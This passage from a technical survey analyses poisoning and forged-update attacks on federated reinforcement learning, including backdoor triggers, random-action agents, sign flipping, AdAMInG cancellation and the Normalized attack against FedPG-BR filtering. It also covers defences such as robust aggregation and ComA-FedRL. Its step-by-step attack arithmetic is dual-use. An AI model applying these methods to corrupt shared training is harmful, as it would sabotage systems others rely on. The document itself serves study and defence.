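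Both descriptions fit the general formulation, but the method Ma and colleagues develop falsifies only rewards. The confusion may arise because they use "observation" to mean an agent's entire record of a run, including its rewards. They say that other variants follow easily from their formulation. This seems optimistic for states, because a reward enters the training objective directly, whereas a false state acts through the policy network and, in actor-critic methods, the critic. The false states would also have to form a believable sequence if anyone might inspect the device's log.

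The nearest experiment comes from a system without a server. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, study agents that share their policies and average the action probabilities:

π(a | s) = (π₁(a | s) + … + π_N(a | s))/N

The Co-Trojan attack splits a backdoor trigger among several malicious agents. It finds the directions in which states vary most during normal play, then divides the remaining directions among the attackers. Each attacker trains with a trigger confined to its own directions, so its policy carries only a fragment of the backdoor and should look less suspicious. Averaging the policies is meant to combine these fragments into the full backdoor.

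Gao and colleagues tested Co-Trojan on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. When the trigger was present, the Breakout paddle missed the ball at crucial moments and the Seaquest submarine dived uncontrollably. Scores were clearly lower than without the trigger, and the damage was similar to that of TrojDRL. The paper plots the scores as learning curves but gives no numerical values.

It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from false states. Gao and colleagues define a trigger in their theory as an addition to the state, but in describing the Breakout experiment they refer to sequences of actions that set off the backdoor. Their experiments also include "strong" and "weak" poisoning. Ma and colleagues, citing TrojDRL, use "weak" for attackers who can falsify states and rewards and "strong" for those who can also change actions. If Gao and colleagues mean the same, their attackers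 may have altered rewards as well.

The theoretical guarantee is also loose. It bounds the difference between the intended backdoor policy and the averaged one by 2LB, where L limits how quickly the action probabilities change with the state and B bounds the expected size of a triggered state. This difference is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, so it cannot exceed 2. The bound is therefore informative only when LB is below 1, and it doesn't tighten as training continues or more attackers join.

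An existing defence may also work against Co-Trojan. Gao and colleagues take their definition of a backdoor from a 2022 paper by Bharti and colleagues, whose defence projects each observed state onto the normal directions before the policy acts on it. Co-Trojan's triggers lie entirely outside these directions, so an exact projection would remove every fragment, however many attackers took part. In practice, the defender would have to estimate the normal directions from clean states. Gao and colleagues leave defences to future work.

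A maze demonstration in the same paper comes closer to the parcel example, although it changes the attacker's environment rather than its observations. An obstacle appears whenever the attacker approaches the shortest path, so the attacker learns to go around. After the agents share policies, a benign agent also takes the longer route without a trigger, even though its own maze has no obstacle. In the cooperative version, two attackers each face half of the obstacle, and the benign agent still learns to avoid the shortest path, again without a trigger.

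Zhang and colleagues use a server and test three backdoor attacks designed for reinforcement learning. Such backdoors often use triggers in the state, but in the paper's threat model, malicious vehicles alter their updates. Zheng and Chen do not name any earlier attack on federated reinforcement learning that perturbs states, and their own attack selects states to exploit without changing them.

There appears to be no published experiment in which one agent in a server-based federation learns from false states while its rewards and training procedure are unaltered, though applied work on vehicles or sensor networks may contain one under another name. A researcher could run one without much difficulty by adding a bounded error to one agent's readings in CartPole, leaving the rest of the training unchanged, and measuring the global policy's reward after each round.

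### Acting at random

Researchers have tested false behaviour more directly with the random-action attack, in which a malicious agent ignores the policy it received, picks every action at random whatever the state, and reports the resulting update. The states, actions and rewards it records can all be true, but its gradient is wrong because the agent computes it as if the policy had chosen the actions.

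Plain policy-gradient methods give a correct estimate only if actions occur in the proportions the policy gives them. Q-learning doesn't require this because its target uses the best next action, whichever action the agent takes next. Random behaviour can therefore still supply valid training data for Q-learning.

The warehouse junction shows how random actions do harm. Let p be the current probability of a right turn. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for left, a robot that turns at random has an expected gradient of 0.5(1 − p). This is positive, so the robot still helps the others learn to turn right. Now add 10 to both rewards. An honest robot's expected gradient remains p(1 − p), because the bonus cancels out when actions follow the policy. The random robot's expected gradient becomes

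0.5 × 11(1 − p) − 0.5 × 10p = 5.5 − 10.5p

This turns negative once p passes 52%. A high return makes every recorded action more likely. Half of this robot's recorded actions are left turns, so its update moves the policy back towards an even split. With three honest robots and a plain average, the updates cancel out when p is about 59%, and learning stalls there.

Fan and colleagues simulated hardware failures by making agents act at random. When three of ten agents did so in HalfCheetah, federated versions of two standard policy-gradient methods, GPOMDP and SVRPG, failed to converge. Both methods also did worse than a single agent training alone when some agents sent random vectors or reversed gradients, but Fan and colleagues describe only random actions as making the task unlearnable. Their own method, which filters the uploads, performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents.

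Fang and colleagues ran the attack with 30 agents, 30% of them malicious. In the inverted pendulum task, plain averaging without an attack earned 1,000, the maximum. Under attack, the policy earned 152.7 when the server used the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. The trimmed mean reached 1,000 under attack when Fang and colleagues trained several groups of agents separately and combined the actions of their policies.

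The junction calculation suggests why trimming might not be enough. The random agents' errors share a direction, because all these agents pull the policy towards random behaviour. Trimming and averaging may therefore not remove these errors as they could remove errors scattered around the honest value. The pull could also have been strong in the inverted pendulum experiment, since high returns come from long runs and Fang and colleagues subtracted no baseline from those returns. They did not test this explanation.

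However, random actions are an imperfect model of broken hardware. If a faulty motor moves randomly while the software logs the actions the policy chose, the logged actions are unrelated to the rewards that follow, so the expected policy gradient is zero. Such an agent adds noise and dilutes the honest updates, but it doesn't pull the policy towards randomness. The attack of Fan and colleagues better represents an agent whose control software ignores the policy and accurately logs the actions it took instead.

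## Forged updates sent to a server that averages

An agent that acts at random can send the server only updates computed from steps it took, but an attacker who controls the upload can send any numbers. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason forged updates are a stronger attack than false data.

### What forging adds to false data

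At the warehouse junction, the fourth robot made five right and five left turns. If it falsifies its rewards but keeps them between 0 and 1, its gradient must lie between −0.25 and 0.25, and its upload between −1.0 and 1.0. To reach the forged value of −7, it would have to record a reward of 7 for every left turn.

In larger policies, an attacker who can only falsify rewards is also limited in the direction of the update, because false rewards change only the weight on each recorded step's ∇ log π(a | s). For example, if the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state, this attacker can't alter the entries for a state it never recorded. An attacker who forges the update itself can write any number into any entry, so it can also send any update that false data would have produced.

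Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved how far this freedom extends. Suppose a server combines the uploads v₁ to vₙ with any fixed, non-zero weights:

F = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

To make F equal any vector U, agent n sends

vₙ = (U − w₁v₁ − … − wₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁)/wₙ

The forged −7 is the case where every weight is 1/4 and U is −1. Uneven weights don't solve the problem, because an agent with a smaller weight can send a larger upload. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which agent was the attacker. The server also can't check an upload by repeating the calculation, because the experience used to compute it stays with the agent.

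The proof assumes the attacker knows everyone else's upload. An ordinary participant has to estimate the other uploads or choose an attack that doesn't require knowing them.

### Random noise and sign flipping

The simplest forgery is a vector of random numbers, which Fang and colleagues draw from a normal distribution. The attacker needs no knowledge of the task or the other agents, but the random errors tend to cancel over time. If agents upload gradients, 100 rounds of honest learning in a steady direction add up to 100 times one round's progress, while 100 rounds of independent noise add up to only about ten times one round's noise. To prevent learning, the noise usually has to be much larger than an honest gradient, which makes it easy to spot.

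Sign flipping does more damage for its size. The attacker computes its true gradient, multiplies it by a negative number and sends the result. If all agents face the same task, the attacker's own gradient is a reasonable estimate of the others', so it needs no further information. Fan and colleagues had three of ten agents send their gradients multiplied by −2.5. If every true gradient is g, the server's average is

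(7g − 3 × 2.5g)/10 = −0.05g

The policy therefore moves slightly in the wrong direction. A multiplier of −2 would only have slowed the learning, because the three attackers need −7/3 to cancel the seven honest agents' updates. A lone attacker among ten agents would need −9.

In CartPole and the lunar lander, this attack did more harm than in HalfCheetah and stopped the averaging versions of GPOMDP and SVRPG from converging.

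Reversing a gradient cancels progress from the current round. If agents upload parameters instead of gradients, an attacker can target everything the federation has learned so far.

### Training for the opposite goal

*Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2021) is an early study of forged parameters in FRL. Its agents have different environments but train one policy that should work in all of them. A single attacker chooses a vector about as large as an honest agent's parameters and uploads it multiplied by λ, so λ measures how much the upload stands out by size. If λ is high enough, almost any non-zero vector will ruin the average.

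The baseline attack uses a policy with random parameters. In the opposite-goal attack, the attacker instead trains a policy in its own environment to earn as little reward as possible, then uploads the scaled parameters. The attacker hopes that this policy and the honest ones will cancel out when the server averages them, leaving every action equally likely. With a large λ, the attack can also push the federation towards harmful actions.

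However, a policy trained to fail is rarely the exact negative of one trained to succeed. Suppose an agent in a maze can move in four directions, and in one state the honest parameters are 3 for moving right and −1 for each other move. An attacker that has learned to crash by moving left has 3 for left and −1 for the rest. Averaging the two equally gives 1 for right and left and −1 for up and down. The agent still moves right 44% of the time, whereas averaging with the exact negative of the honest parameters would have reduced this to 25%.

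Differences between environments weaken the attack further, because the attacker learns nothing about how to fail in situations that never arise in its own environment.

### Cancelling the others' average

Anwar and Raychowdhury's main attack is AdAMInG, short for Adversarial Attack by Minimizing Information Gain. The attacker calculates the average of the other agents' uploads and sends its negative. In the IPM attack on supervised federated learning, the attacker likewise sends the opposite of the estimated honest update.

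The calculation starts from the server's averaging rule. In this system, each agent i receives a mixture of its own upload θᵢ and everyone else's:

θᵢ⁺ = αθᵢ + β × (sum of the other uploads)

The weights satisfy α + (n − 1)β = 1. As training proceeds, both approach 1/n, and the mixture becomes a plain average. The attacker, agent l, knows its own last upload θₗ and the reply θₗ⁺. It can therefore solve for m, the average of the other agents' uploads:

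m = (θₗ⁺ − αθₗ)/((n − 1)β)

It then uploads −λm. If the honest average is still close to m in the next round, a plain average gives

((n − 1)m − λm)/n = m(n − 1 − λ)/n

A fraction (n − 1 − λ)/n of the honest average survives. With λ = n − 1, nothing survives.

In this example, three honest agents and one attacker send updates to the server. The honest agents upload 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 in each of two successive rounds. In the first round, the attacker uploads 3.0 to blend in, and the server returns an average of 3.0. The attacker multiplies this by 4 and subtracts its own 3.0 to learn that the other three uploads sum to 9.0 and average 3.0. The table shows the attacker's options for the second round. If the number is the parameter of the warehouse policy, the last column gives the chance of turning right.

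| Attacker's choice | Upload | New average | Share of honest average | Chance of a right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% | 95% |
| λ = 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 75% | 90% |
| λ = 1 | −3 | 1.5 | 50% | 82% |
| λ = 3 | −9 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Anwar and Raychowdhury's printed formula for the upload, λ(αθₗ⁺ − θₗ)/β, doesn't lead to the result they derive from it, because it swaps the upload and the reply and omits the division by n − 1. If the attacker sends −3 and receives 1.5, the printed formula with λ = 1 gives +13.5 as the next upload, which would strengthen the policy the attacker is trying to erase. The corrected formula gives −3 again.

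To cancel the honest updates completely, an attacker must send an upload three times the size of an honest one when there are four agents, and 99 times the size when there are 100. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes how attackers often limit the size of their updates to balance damage against stealth. A forged upload of ordinary size can still stand out, as −3 does beside 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 because of its opposite sign. A server that took the median of these four uploads would return 2.9.

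AdAMInG aims for zero because this usually requires a smaller upload than steering the policy towards bad actions. In the example, the attacker would have to send −21 to bring the average to −3. AdAMInG also saves computation, since the attacker doesn't have to train or even run a policy. It only has to store its last upload and the server's reply, though this takes twice as much memory as either of the other two attacks.

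The attacker's estimate is always one round old. This matters little if the attack begins with training, when all parameters start at zero and change slowly. If the attack begins later, the first forged upload of −9 brings the average to 0, and the honest agents restart from there. The second forged upload is also −9 because it is based on their old uploads, and it overshoots by taking the average to about −2.25. The robots then turn right only about 10% of the time.

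### How small losses add up

With 12 agents and λ = 1, the server's average is ten-twelfths of the honest average, a loss of about 17% each round. The losses compound because the honest agents start the next round from the reduced parameters. If they learned nothing new, less than a fifth of the original value would remain after ten rounds.

In practice, they keep learning. Suppose each honest agent adds the same amount u to a parameter in every round. The parameter stops growing when the attack removes as much as the agents add:

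θ = (θ + u)(n − 1 − λ)/n

Solving for θ gives

θ = u(n − 1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

With 12 agents and λ = 1, the parameter gets stuck at 5u, or five rounds' worth of learning. With 100 agents, the limit rises to 49u. A higher learning rate also raises the limit by making u larger. In real training, u also changes with the policy, so these limits are approximate, but they match Anwar and Raychowdhury's account, in which learning stalls when the honest and malicious updates balance.

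The same arithmetic applies to any forged parameters. If the attacker uploads the same vector v every round, the global model settles at v + (n − 1)u, which is close to v once the honest agents' steps become small. An attacker can therefore use many ordinary-sized uploads in place of one enormous one. This doesn't carry over directly to systems that upload gradients, where the server adds each update to the existing model and honest agents can send larger corrections as the policy gets worse.

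### Results in mazes

Anwar and Raychowdhury tested the attacks on 12 agents, each in its own maze of 10 by 10 cells. An agent sees only whether each neighbouring cell is free, deadly or the goal, which gives 81 possible states. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a deadly cell, 0.1 for moving closer to the goal and −0.1 for moving further away. The policy is a table of parameters, and setting them all to zero makes all four moves equally likely.

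They measured the win ratio, the share of attempts in which the honest agents reached their goals. Their "probability of successful attack" is the relative fall in this ratio, so an attack that reduced it from 80% to 20% would score 75%.

At λ = 11, all three attacks lowered the win ratio by more than 96%. At λ = 1, AdAMInG still lowered it by 98%, while the random and opposite-goal attacks lowered it about half as much. The opposite-goal attack was slightly more effective than sending random parameters, but less effective at higher learning rates. Anwar and Raychowdhury attribute this to states that occur in other mazes but not in the attacker's.

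The results at λ = 1 allow a rough comparison of false data and forged updates at equal size. The opposite-goal attacker here uploads a policy that it trained on reversed rewards, much as an unrestricted reward poisoner would, although it keeps its own policy from round to round. AdAMInG did about twice the damage without using any experience.

As the formula predicts, AdAMInG became less effective with more agents or a higher learning rate. Anwar and Raychowdhury also compared eight agents at λ = 1 with 12 agents at λ = 2. In both cases 75% of the honest average survives each round, and the win ratio fell by 99.75% and 99.49%. Both drops are close to the maximum, so they are a weak test of the formula, but the rewards during training also followed similar curves. Because adding agents weakened the attack, the experiments seem to have used the correct calculation and not the printed one.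 Without the division by n − 1, λ = 1 would cancel the honest average in a federation of any size.

### Results with drones

In the second test, four simulated drones learned to fly through different indoor spaces without hitting anything. One of the four was malicious. A neural network received images from the front camera and chose among 25 actions, and training lasted 4,000 episodes. Without an attack, the honest drones flew an average of 1,137 metres before crashing. Under AdAMInG they flew 6 metres, 99.5% less. The random attack reduced the distance only to 1,098 metres and the opposite-goal attack to 1,076.

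Neural networks may be especially sensitive to this attack because each layer multiplies the signal by its own weights. In a five-layer network with ReLU activation and no constant terms, halving all the weights divides the output by 32. If all the weights reach zero, the network gives the same output for every image, and its weights may no longer receive a gradient that would let them recover.

The weakness of the other two attacks is harder to explain. In a plain average of four, any upload unrelated to the honest parameters displaces a quarter of their value each round, so random parameters sent after every episode should have done serious damage. The honest agents may have kept most of their own parameters because α was high, but the paper reports neither α nor λ for this test. The result is good evidence that AdAMInG can ruin a neural policy, but weaker evidence of how much better it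 is than the other attacks.

More recent results show that forged updates of ordinary size don't always work against a plain average. Zheng and Chen had 10 of 30 agents rescale their malicious updates to the size of their honest ones. The attack lowered the return by 351 points in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, but by less than 2 in CartPole. In the lunar lander task, the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the clean one.

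### Testing policies in other agents' environments

Anwar and Raychowdhury's defence, ComA-FedRL (Communication Adaptive Federated RL), reduces how often suspicious agents contribute. It works as follows:

1. Agents first train alone, for 600 episodes in the mazes and 1,000 with the drones.
2. At intervals, the server sends each agent's policy to another agent chosen at random, which runs the policy in its own environment and reports the total reward.
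3. The server averages the rewards for each policy and compares the result with a threshold.
4. Agents whose policies score above the threshold communicate often. Those below it are suspects and communicate less often.
5. The server repeats the tests during training. If an agent fails again, its communication interval doubles. If it passes, it returns to the short interval.

ComA-FedRL never removes an agent, because an honest one might fail a test by accident. In the mazes, the server wrongly marked one honest agent as suspect early in training under the random attack, but later cleared it. The method relies on the environments being similar enough for a good policy from one to do reasonably well in another. An honest agent with an unusual environment could remain marked as suspect throughout training.

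In the mazes, the defence kept the fall in win ratio below 10% for all three attacks. With the drones, it raised the flight distance under AdAMInG from 6 metres to 1,042, compared with 1,156 when ComA-FedRL ran without an attacker. Under the opposite-goal attack, the drones flew 1,028 metres with the defence, slightly less than the 1,076 they flew under plain averaging.

When Ma and colleagues weighted policies by test performance, the server ran the tests itself. In ComA-FedRL the agents run them, so the server needs no environment of its own, but it has to share individual policies with other agents and rely on the scores they report. A malicious agent can't tell whose policy it has received, so it gives every policy a low score, whatever its performance, to make honest agents look suspicious.

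The experiments include this attack, with the malicious agent always reporting −1. Repeated testing limits the damage, since most of an honest policy's scores come from honest agents. In a federation of four, an honest policy that earns 2 everywhere would receive scores of 2, 2 and −1 from the others, for an average of 1. But ComA-FedRL takes a plain average of the scores, so a single false score can shift the result by any amount, just as a forged update can. If the attacker reported −100, the policy's average would fall to −32. Every honest agent could then drop below the threshold, and the federation would lose much of the benefit of training together. The server could prevent this by limiting the range of scores it accepts.

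An attacker could also submit a good policy while the agents train alone, then start forging updates once averaging begins. Later tests might expose the attacker, but the paper's pseudocode schedules them only for episodes in which every agent communicates. Each time the server doubles a suspect's communication interval, it can therefore delay the next test for all agents.

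## Robust aggregation and the attacks designed against it

A server can also defend itself without testing policies, by changing how it combines the uploads. For instance, the median barely moved under the forged −3 in the four-agent AdAMInG example. An aggregation rule is Byzantine-robust if a minority of arbitrary uploads can move its result only a limited distance.

### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

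In a simple example, five agents upload gradients for a policy with two parameters. The four honest agents upload (2, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2.5, 1.5), and an attacker uploads (−20, −21).

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the five values and takes the middle one, so −20, 2, 2, 3 and 3 give 2. The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time, but it discards the c largest and c smallest values and averages the rest. With c = 1, it averages 2, 2 and 3. The geometric median treats each upload as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all five.

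| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest four | (2.50, 1.50) |
| Plain average of all five | (−2.00, −3.00) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.00, 1.00) |
| Trimmed mean, c = 1 | (2.33, 1.33) |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 1.21) |

If the attacker moves its vector further away along the same line, only the plain average changes, so a more extreme vector is no more effective against the three robust rules. The attacker could instead copy the honest upload (2, 1), and those rules would still return the values in the table. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it every round without sending anything unusual.

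The trimmed mean also requires c to be at least the number of attackers. If a second attacker replaces the honest agent at (3, 2) and also sends (−20, −21), trimming removes only one of the two forged values, and the trimmed mean of the first parameter falls to −5.33. The median of that parameter is still 2.

### Why honest gradients are hard to tell from forged ones

Detecting a forged upload requires knowing how much honest uploads normally differ. In reinforcement learning they can differ a lot, because agents running the same policy collect different trajectories. At the warehouse junction with θ = 0, the expected gradient is 0.25, but a single run gives either 0.5 or 0. If each robot uploads after one run, an attacker that sends 0 looks like an honest robot that happened to turn left. When each robot averages 1,000 runs before uploading, nearly all honest uploads lie within 0.02 of 0.25,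 so the attacker's 0 is easy to detect.

Fan and colleagues point out that high variance leaves FRL open to attacks that are hard to distinguish from noise, which conventional robust methods fail to stop. Differences between the agents' environments increase this variance further, as Zhang and colleagues note for vehicles.

The policy also changes between rounds, so earlier gradients are an imperfect guide to what an honest upload should look like now. A successful attack can make the next forgery easier to hide by increasing the noise relative to the expected gradient. When the forged −7 left the robots turning right only 27% of the time, the standard deviation of a single run's gradient rose to 1.6 times the expected gradient, from 1.0 times at the start.

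### How FedPG-BR filters uploads

Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience) to control this noise. Each of K agents computes its gradient from B trajectories. The method assumes that the gradient from any single trajectory lies within a fixed distance σ of the true gradient. Averaging narrows the spread, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all honest uploads lie within a distance h of one another:

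h = 2σ√(V/B), where V = 2 log(2K/δ)

Four times as many trajectories halve h for a given δ. The server uses h as follows:

1. It marks an upload as a candidate if more than half of all uploads, counting itself, lie within h of it.
2. It averages the candidates and picks the one nearest to that average as the reference. This is the method's vector median.
3. It keeps every upload within h of the reference and averages those.
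4. If it has kept fewer than (1 − α)K uploads, where α is the share of faulty agents, it repeats the procedure with the wider threshold 2σ.

With h = 1.5, this filter removes (−20, −21) from the five uploads above and returns (2.5, 1.5). If the attacker copies (2, 1), the filter keeps the copy and returns (2.4, 1.4). The last step also requires a value for α, which the server would have to guess in practice.

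Fang and colleagues describe the filter as checking both direction and magnitude, but the published algorithm checks only the distance between vectors. This restricts direction when h is small compared with the gradient. For a reference of length 1, an accepted upload can point at most 30° away from it when h is 0.5, and in any direction when h is larger than 1.

Fan and colleagues say their two thresholds ensure that the filter never removes an honest gradient. This is slightly too strong, because the server can pick a forged upload as its reference and then discard an honest one. Suppose a policy has one parameter, the true gradient is 0 and h = 2. Six honest agents upload 1, a seventh uploads −1, and three attackers upload 3, 3 and 1.2. All ten uploads qualify as candidates, and their average is 1.22, so the server picks the forged 1.2 as its reference. It then discards the honest −1 and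 keeps both 3s. This arrangement is unlikely, and the damage is still bounded, because at least one honest upload is always within h of the reference.

### The server's own trajectories

After filtering, the server improves the policy using trajectories that it collects itself. It takes a random number of steps, B/b on average, and before each one it runs b trajectories with its current policy θₙ. Each step follows the direction

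v = μ + average of [ g(τ; θₙ) − ω g(τ; θ₀) ]

Here μ is the filtered average, θ₀ is the policy the agents used, and g(τ; θ) is the gradient computed from trajectory τ. The importance weight ω is the probability of τ under θ₀ divided by its probability under θₙ. It corrects for the server sampling with the newer policy, θₙ. At the junction, if the chance of a right turn has risen from 50% to 60%, a right turn gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and a left turn gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25.

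The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the agents computed theirs. Both terms use the same trajectories, so much of their noise cancels. This variance reduction can help even when nobody attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' driving simulations, it raised the share of scenarios without a collision from 83% to 100% under plain averaging, and from 73% to 89% for a single agent.

However, the server's trajectories can't correct a poisoned μ. At the first step, θₙ equals θ₀, so the bracket is zero and the server's update is just μ. At later steps, the bracket adds, on average, only the change in the true gradient from θ₀ to θₙ. Any error in μ therefore remains in every step of that round.

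### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fan and colleagues proved that after T rounds, the policy FedPG-BR returns satisfies

E‖∇J‖² ≤ 2Ψ(J* − J₀)/(T B^(1/3)) + 8σ²/((1 − α)²KB) + 96α²σ²V/((1 − α)²B)

J₀ is the starting policy's expected return, J* is the highest possible expected return, and Ψ is a constant that depends on how smooth the problem is. The term with J* − J₀ shrinks as training continues, and the middle term shrinks as more agents join. The last term measures the effect of faulty agents and is zero when α is zero. Otherwise, it shrinks only with larger batches, not with more rounds or agents.

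The number of trajectories each agent needs to bring E‖∇J‖² down to ε is at most of the order

1/(ε^(5/3) K^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)

Ignoring constants, the part due to faulty agents becomes the larger of the two once α²K exceeds 1. With 30% of agents faulty, this happens at 12 agents. At that fraction, the bound guarantees at most about a fivefold saving over training alone, however many agents join.

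The theorem requires that fewer than half of the agents are faulty and that all agents face the same task. It also assumes the bound σ, smooth policies, importance weights with limited variance, and a trustworthy server with its own copy of the environment. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) later gave guarantees for a method that needs no central server.

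A small gradient means only that small changes to the policy no longer improve it much. The policy may still be poor, since the return of a neural policy usually has many local maxima. No comparable method offers a stronger guarantee for such problems, but this guarantee still holds when an attacker steers training towards a bad local maximum.

### An early test against informed attackers

FedPG-BR withstood random noise, random actions and reversed gradients from three of ten agents. Fan and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the three attackers know the filter and cooperate. The attackers average their own honest gradients to estimate the true one, estimate the spread σ̄ as half the largest distance between any two of those gradients, and each send the average plus 3σ̄. In CartPole, the lunar lander and HalfCheetah, FedPG-BR performed only slightly worse than with ten honest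 agents and clearly better than one agent training alone.

This attack may have been a weak test of the filter. The formula adds a single number, 3σ̄, to a vector. If the attackers add it to every parameter of a policy with 400 parameters, the shift has a length of 60σ̄, which the filter would probably reject. The shift also has no particular relation to the gradient, so it might do little harm even if the filter accepted it.

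### Changing the direction of the update

Two stronger attacks came from supervised federated learning. The Trim attack, published in 2020, targets the median and the trimmed mean. It forges values for each parameter separately to move the aggregate as far as possible from its value without the attack. The Shejwalkar attack, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, instead forges the vector as a whole to maximise the distance between the aggregates with and without the attack. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, neither attack did much damage to FedPG-BR.

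Fang and colleagues argue that distance is the wrong thing to maximise. In a two-parameter example, suppose the honest aggregate equals the true gradient, (1, 0). For a small step, the return improves in proportion to the dot product of the aggregate and the true gradient.

| Aggregate after the attack | Distance from (1, 0) | Change in direction | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.00 | 0° | 3.0 |
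| (0.2, 0) | 0.80 | 0° | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 90° | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1.50 | 180° | −0.5 |

An attacker who maximises distance from the honest aggregate would choose (3, 0), which speeds up learning unless the step is so long that it overshoots. The aggregate (−0.5, 0) is closer to it but makes the policy worse.

Their Normalized attack therefore scales both aggregates to length 1 before comparing them. If a is the honest aggregate and a′ the one after the attack, the attacker maximises

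‖ a/‖a‖ − a′/‖a′‖ ‖

This is 0 when the two point the same way, 1.41 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The attacker can't solve the problem with calculus, because a filter like FedPG-BR's either accepts or rejects an upload and so has no useful derivative. It searches by trial and error in two stages:

1. To choose the direction, it starts from a/‖a‖ and adds λΔ. The vector Δ has an entry of −1 wherever the average honest update is positive and +1 wherever it is negative. The attacker runs the aggregation rule on the result, measures the change in direction, and raises λ if the change grew or lowers it if not.
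2. To choose the length, it keeps that direction and adjusts the size of the forged update in the same way.

With a/‖a‖ = (0.8, 0.6), Δ is (−1, −1). A λ of 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.1), which is 18° from the honest direction, and a λ of 1 gives (−0.2, −0.4), which is 153° from it. Each malicious agent sends its forged update to the server, and the attacker repeats the search in the next round.

The size of the noise determines how far such an attack can turn a filtered average. Suppose 30% of the agents are malicious and the filter accepts forged updates up to a certain distance from the honest average. If that distance equals the length of the honest average, the attackers can turn the aggregate by at most 17°. The limit rises to 37° at twice the length and 64° at three times, and beyond 3.3 times the attackers can reverse the aggregate. The filter therefore protects the policy less as the gradient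 shrinks relative to the noise. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that the gradient falls to a level set partly by the noise.

### Results with nine malicious agents

Fang and colleagues tested the Normalized attack on 30 agents, nine of them malicious. With FedPG-BR, the test reward in CartPole fell from 500, the maximum, to 101.4. With median aggregation, the test reward in Lunar Lander fell from 219.3 to −33.3. Of the five attacks they compared, only the Normalized attack substantially damaged FedPG-BR in all three tasks.

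These results are for an attacker that sees every agent's update. An attacker that saw only the updates of its own nine agents estimated the honest aggregate from what those agents would have sent if they were honest. FedPG-BR's reward in CartPole then fell to 242.6, so the attack did about two-thirds as much damage as it did with full knowledge.

The attack also worked when it began halfway through training. When the agents' rewards differed slightly at random, FedPG-BR scored below 100 under attack. Removing either search stage, or the scaling to length 1, generally weakened the attack. FedPG-BR was more vulnerable to the perturbation built from plus and minus signs than to those built from the average update or the standard deviation of the updates. In CartPole, the geometric median was also vulnerable, as was FLAME, which groups updates by direction, discards suspicious ones and adds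 noise.

The experiments don't refute Fan and colleagues' theorem, partly because they use settings outside its conditions. Fang and colleagues set δ to 0.6 for FedPG-BR, but the theorem requires δ to be at most 1/(5KB), which is 1/2,400 for their CartPole test. The larger δ makes h smaller and the filter stricter, so the filter should be harder to fool but is also more likely to reject honest uploads.

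The attacker has to know the aggregation rule, because it runs the rule to evaluate each trial. Fan and colleagues have published FedPG-BR's code, so a server operator who uses it can't rely on secrecy, although an attacker would still have to guess settings such as σ. The attack is also untargeted.

Fang and colleagues offer no theoretical analysis of the attack, arguing that small deviations over many rounds are hard to model and that practical damage matters more. Without a theory, it is hard to predict how the damage depends on batch size or the number of attackers. The search also tries only one fixed Δ at a time, so stronger attacks of this kind may exist.

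### Tests from 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested several rules in simulated motorway driving, with two malicious agents out of ten and attackers who knew every agent's gradient. MinMax and MinSum, two more attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, push a forged update away from the honest ones while limiting its distance from them to what is normal among honest updates. The table gives the share of scenarios without a collision:

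| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | FedPG-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trim | 15% | 7% | 7% | 100% |
| MinMax | 13% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| MinSum | 10% | 14% | 100% | 14% |
| FTI | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |

Attacks older than the Normalized attack thus defeated FedPG-BR. The study did not include the Normalized attack itself. No rule in the table withstood every attack. Almost every result in the study is either 100% or below 30%, so the figures show whether training collapsed but show little about intermediate damage. The evidence is also not fully independent, since Minghong Fang co-wrote both this study and the Normalized attack paper.

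Zhang and colleagues' own rule, SecApp, had no collisions under any of these attacks. It picks a central gradient much as FedPG-BR does, then keeps each upload whose distance from the previous round's aggregate is at most λ times the central gradient's distance from it. Of the five values tested, only λ = 10 withstood every attack. Under MinSum, the collision-free share was 15% with λ = 1 and 23% with λ = 100.

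Zheng and Chen, a separate group, tested their rescaled updates against several aggregation rules. In the lunar lander task, the updates did no harm under plain averaging, but they cut the return by 288 points under FedPG-BR, 434 under the median and 193 under the trimmed mean. In Acrobot, the return fell by 71 points under FedPG-BR and 285 under the median, both smaller losses than under plain averaging. A robust rule can therefore do better or worse than plain averaging, depending on the task.

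In Zheng and Chen's experiments, the trimmed mean discarded only five values at each end, too few to remove ten attackers who push in the same direction. Their paper also lists λ̂ = 1.0 and ζ̂ = 0.02 as FedPG-BR thresholds, but in Fang and colleagues' paper these are the Normalized attack's search steps for the lunar lander. Zheng and Chen's version of FedPG-BR may therefore differ from the original.

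Robust aggregation withstood attacks better in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026), which tested federated Q-learning on a small synthetic problem. An attack that adapted its direction to the current error in the Q-values did little more harm than simpler attacks.

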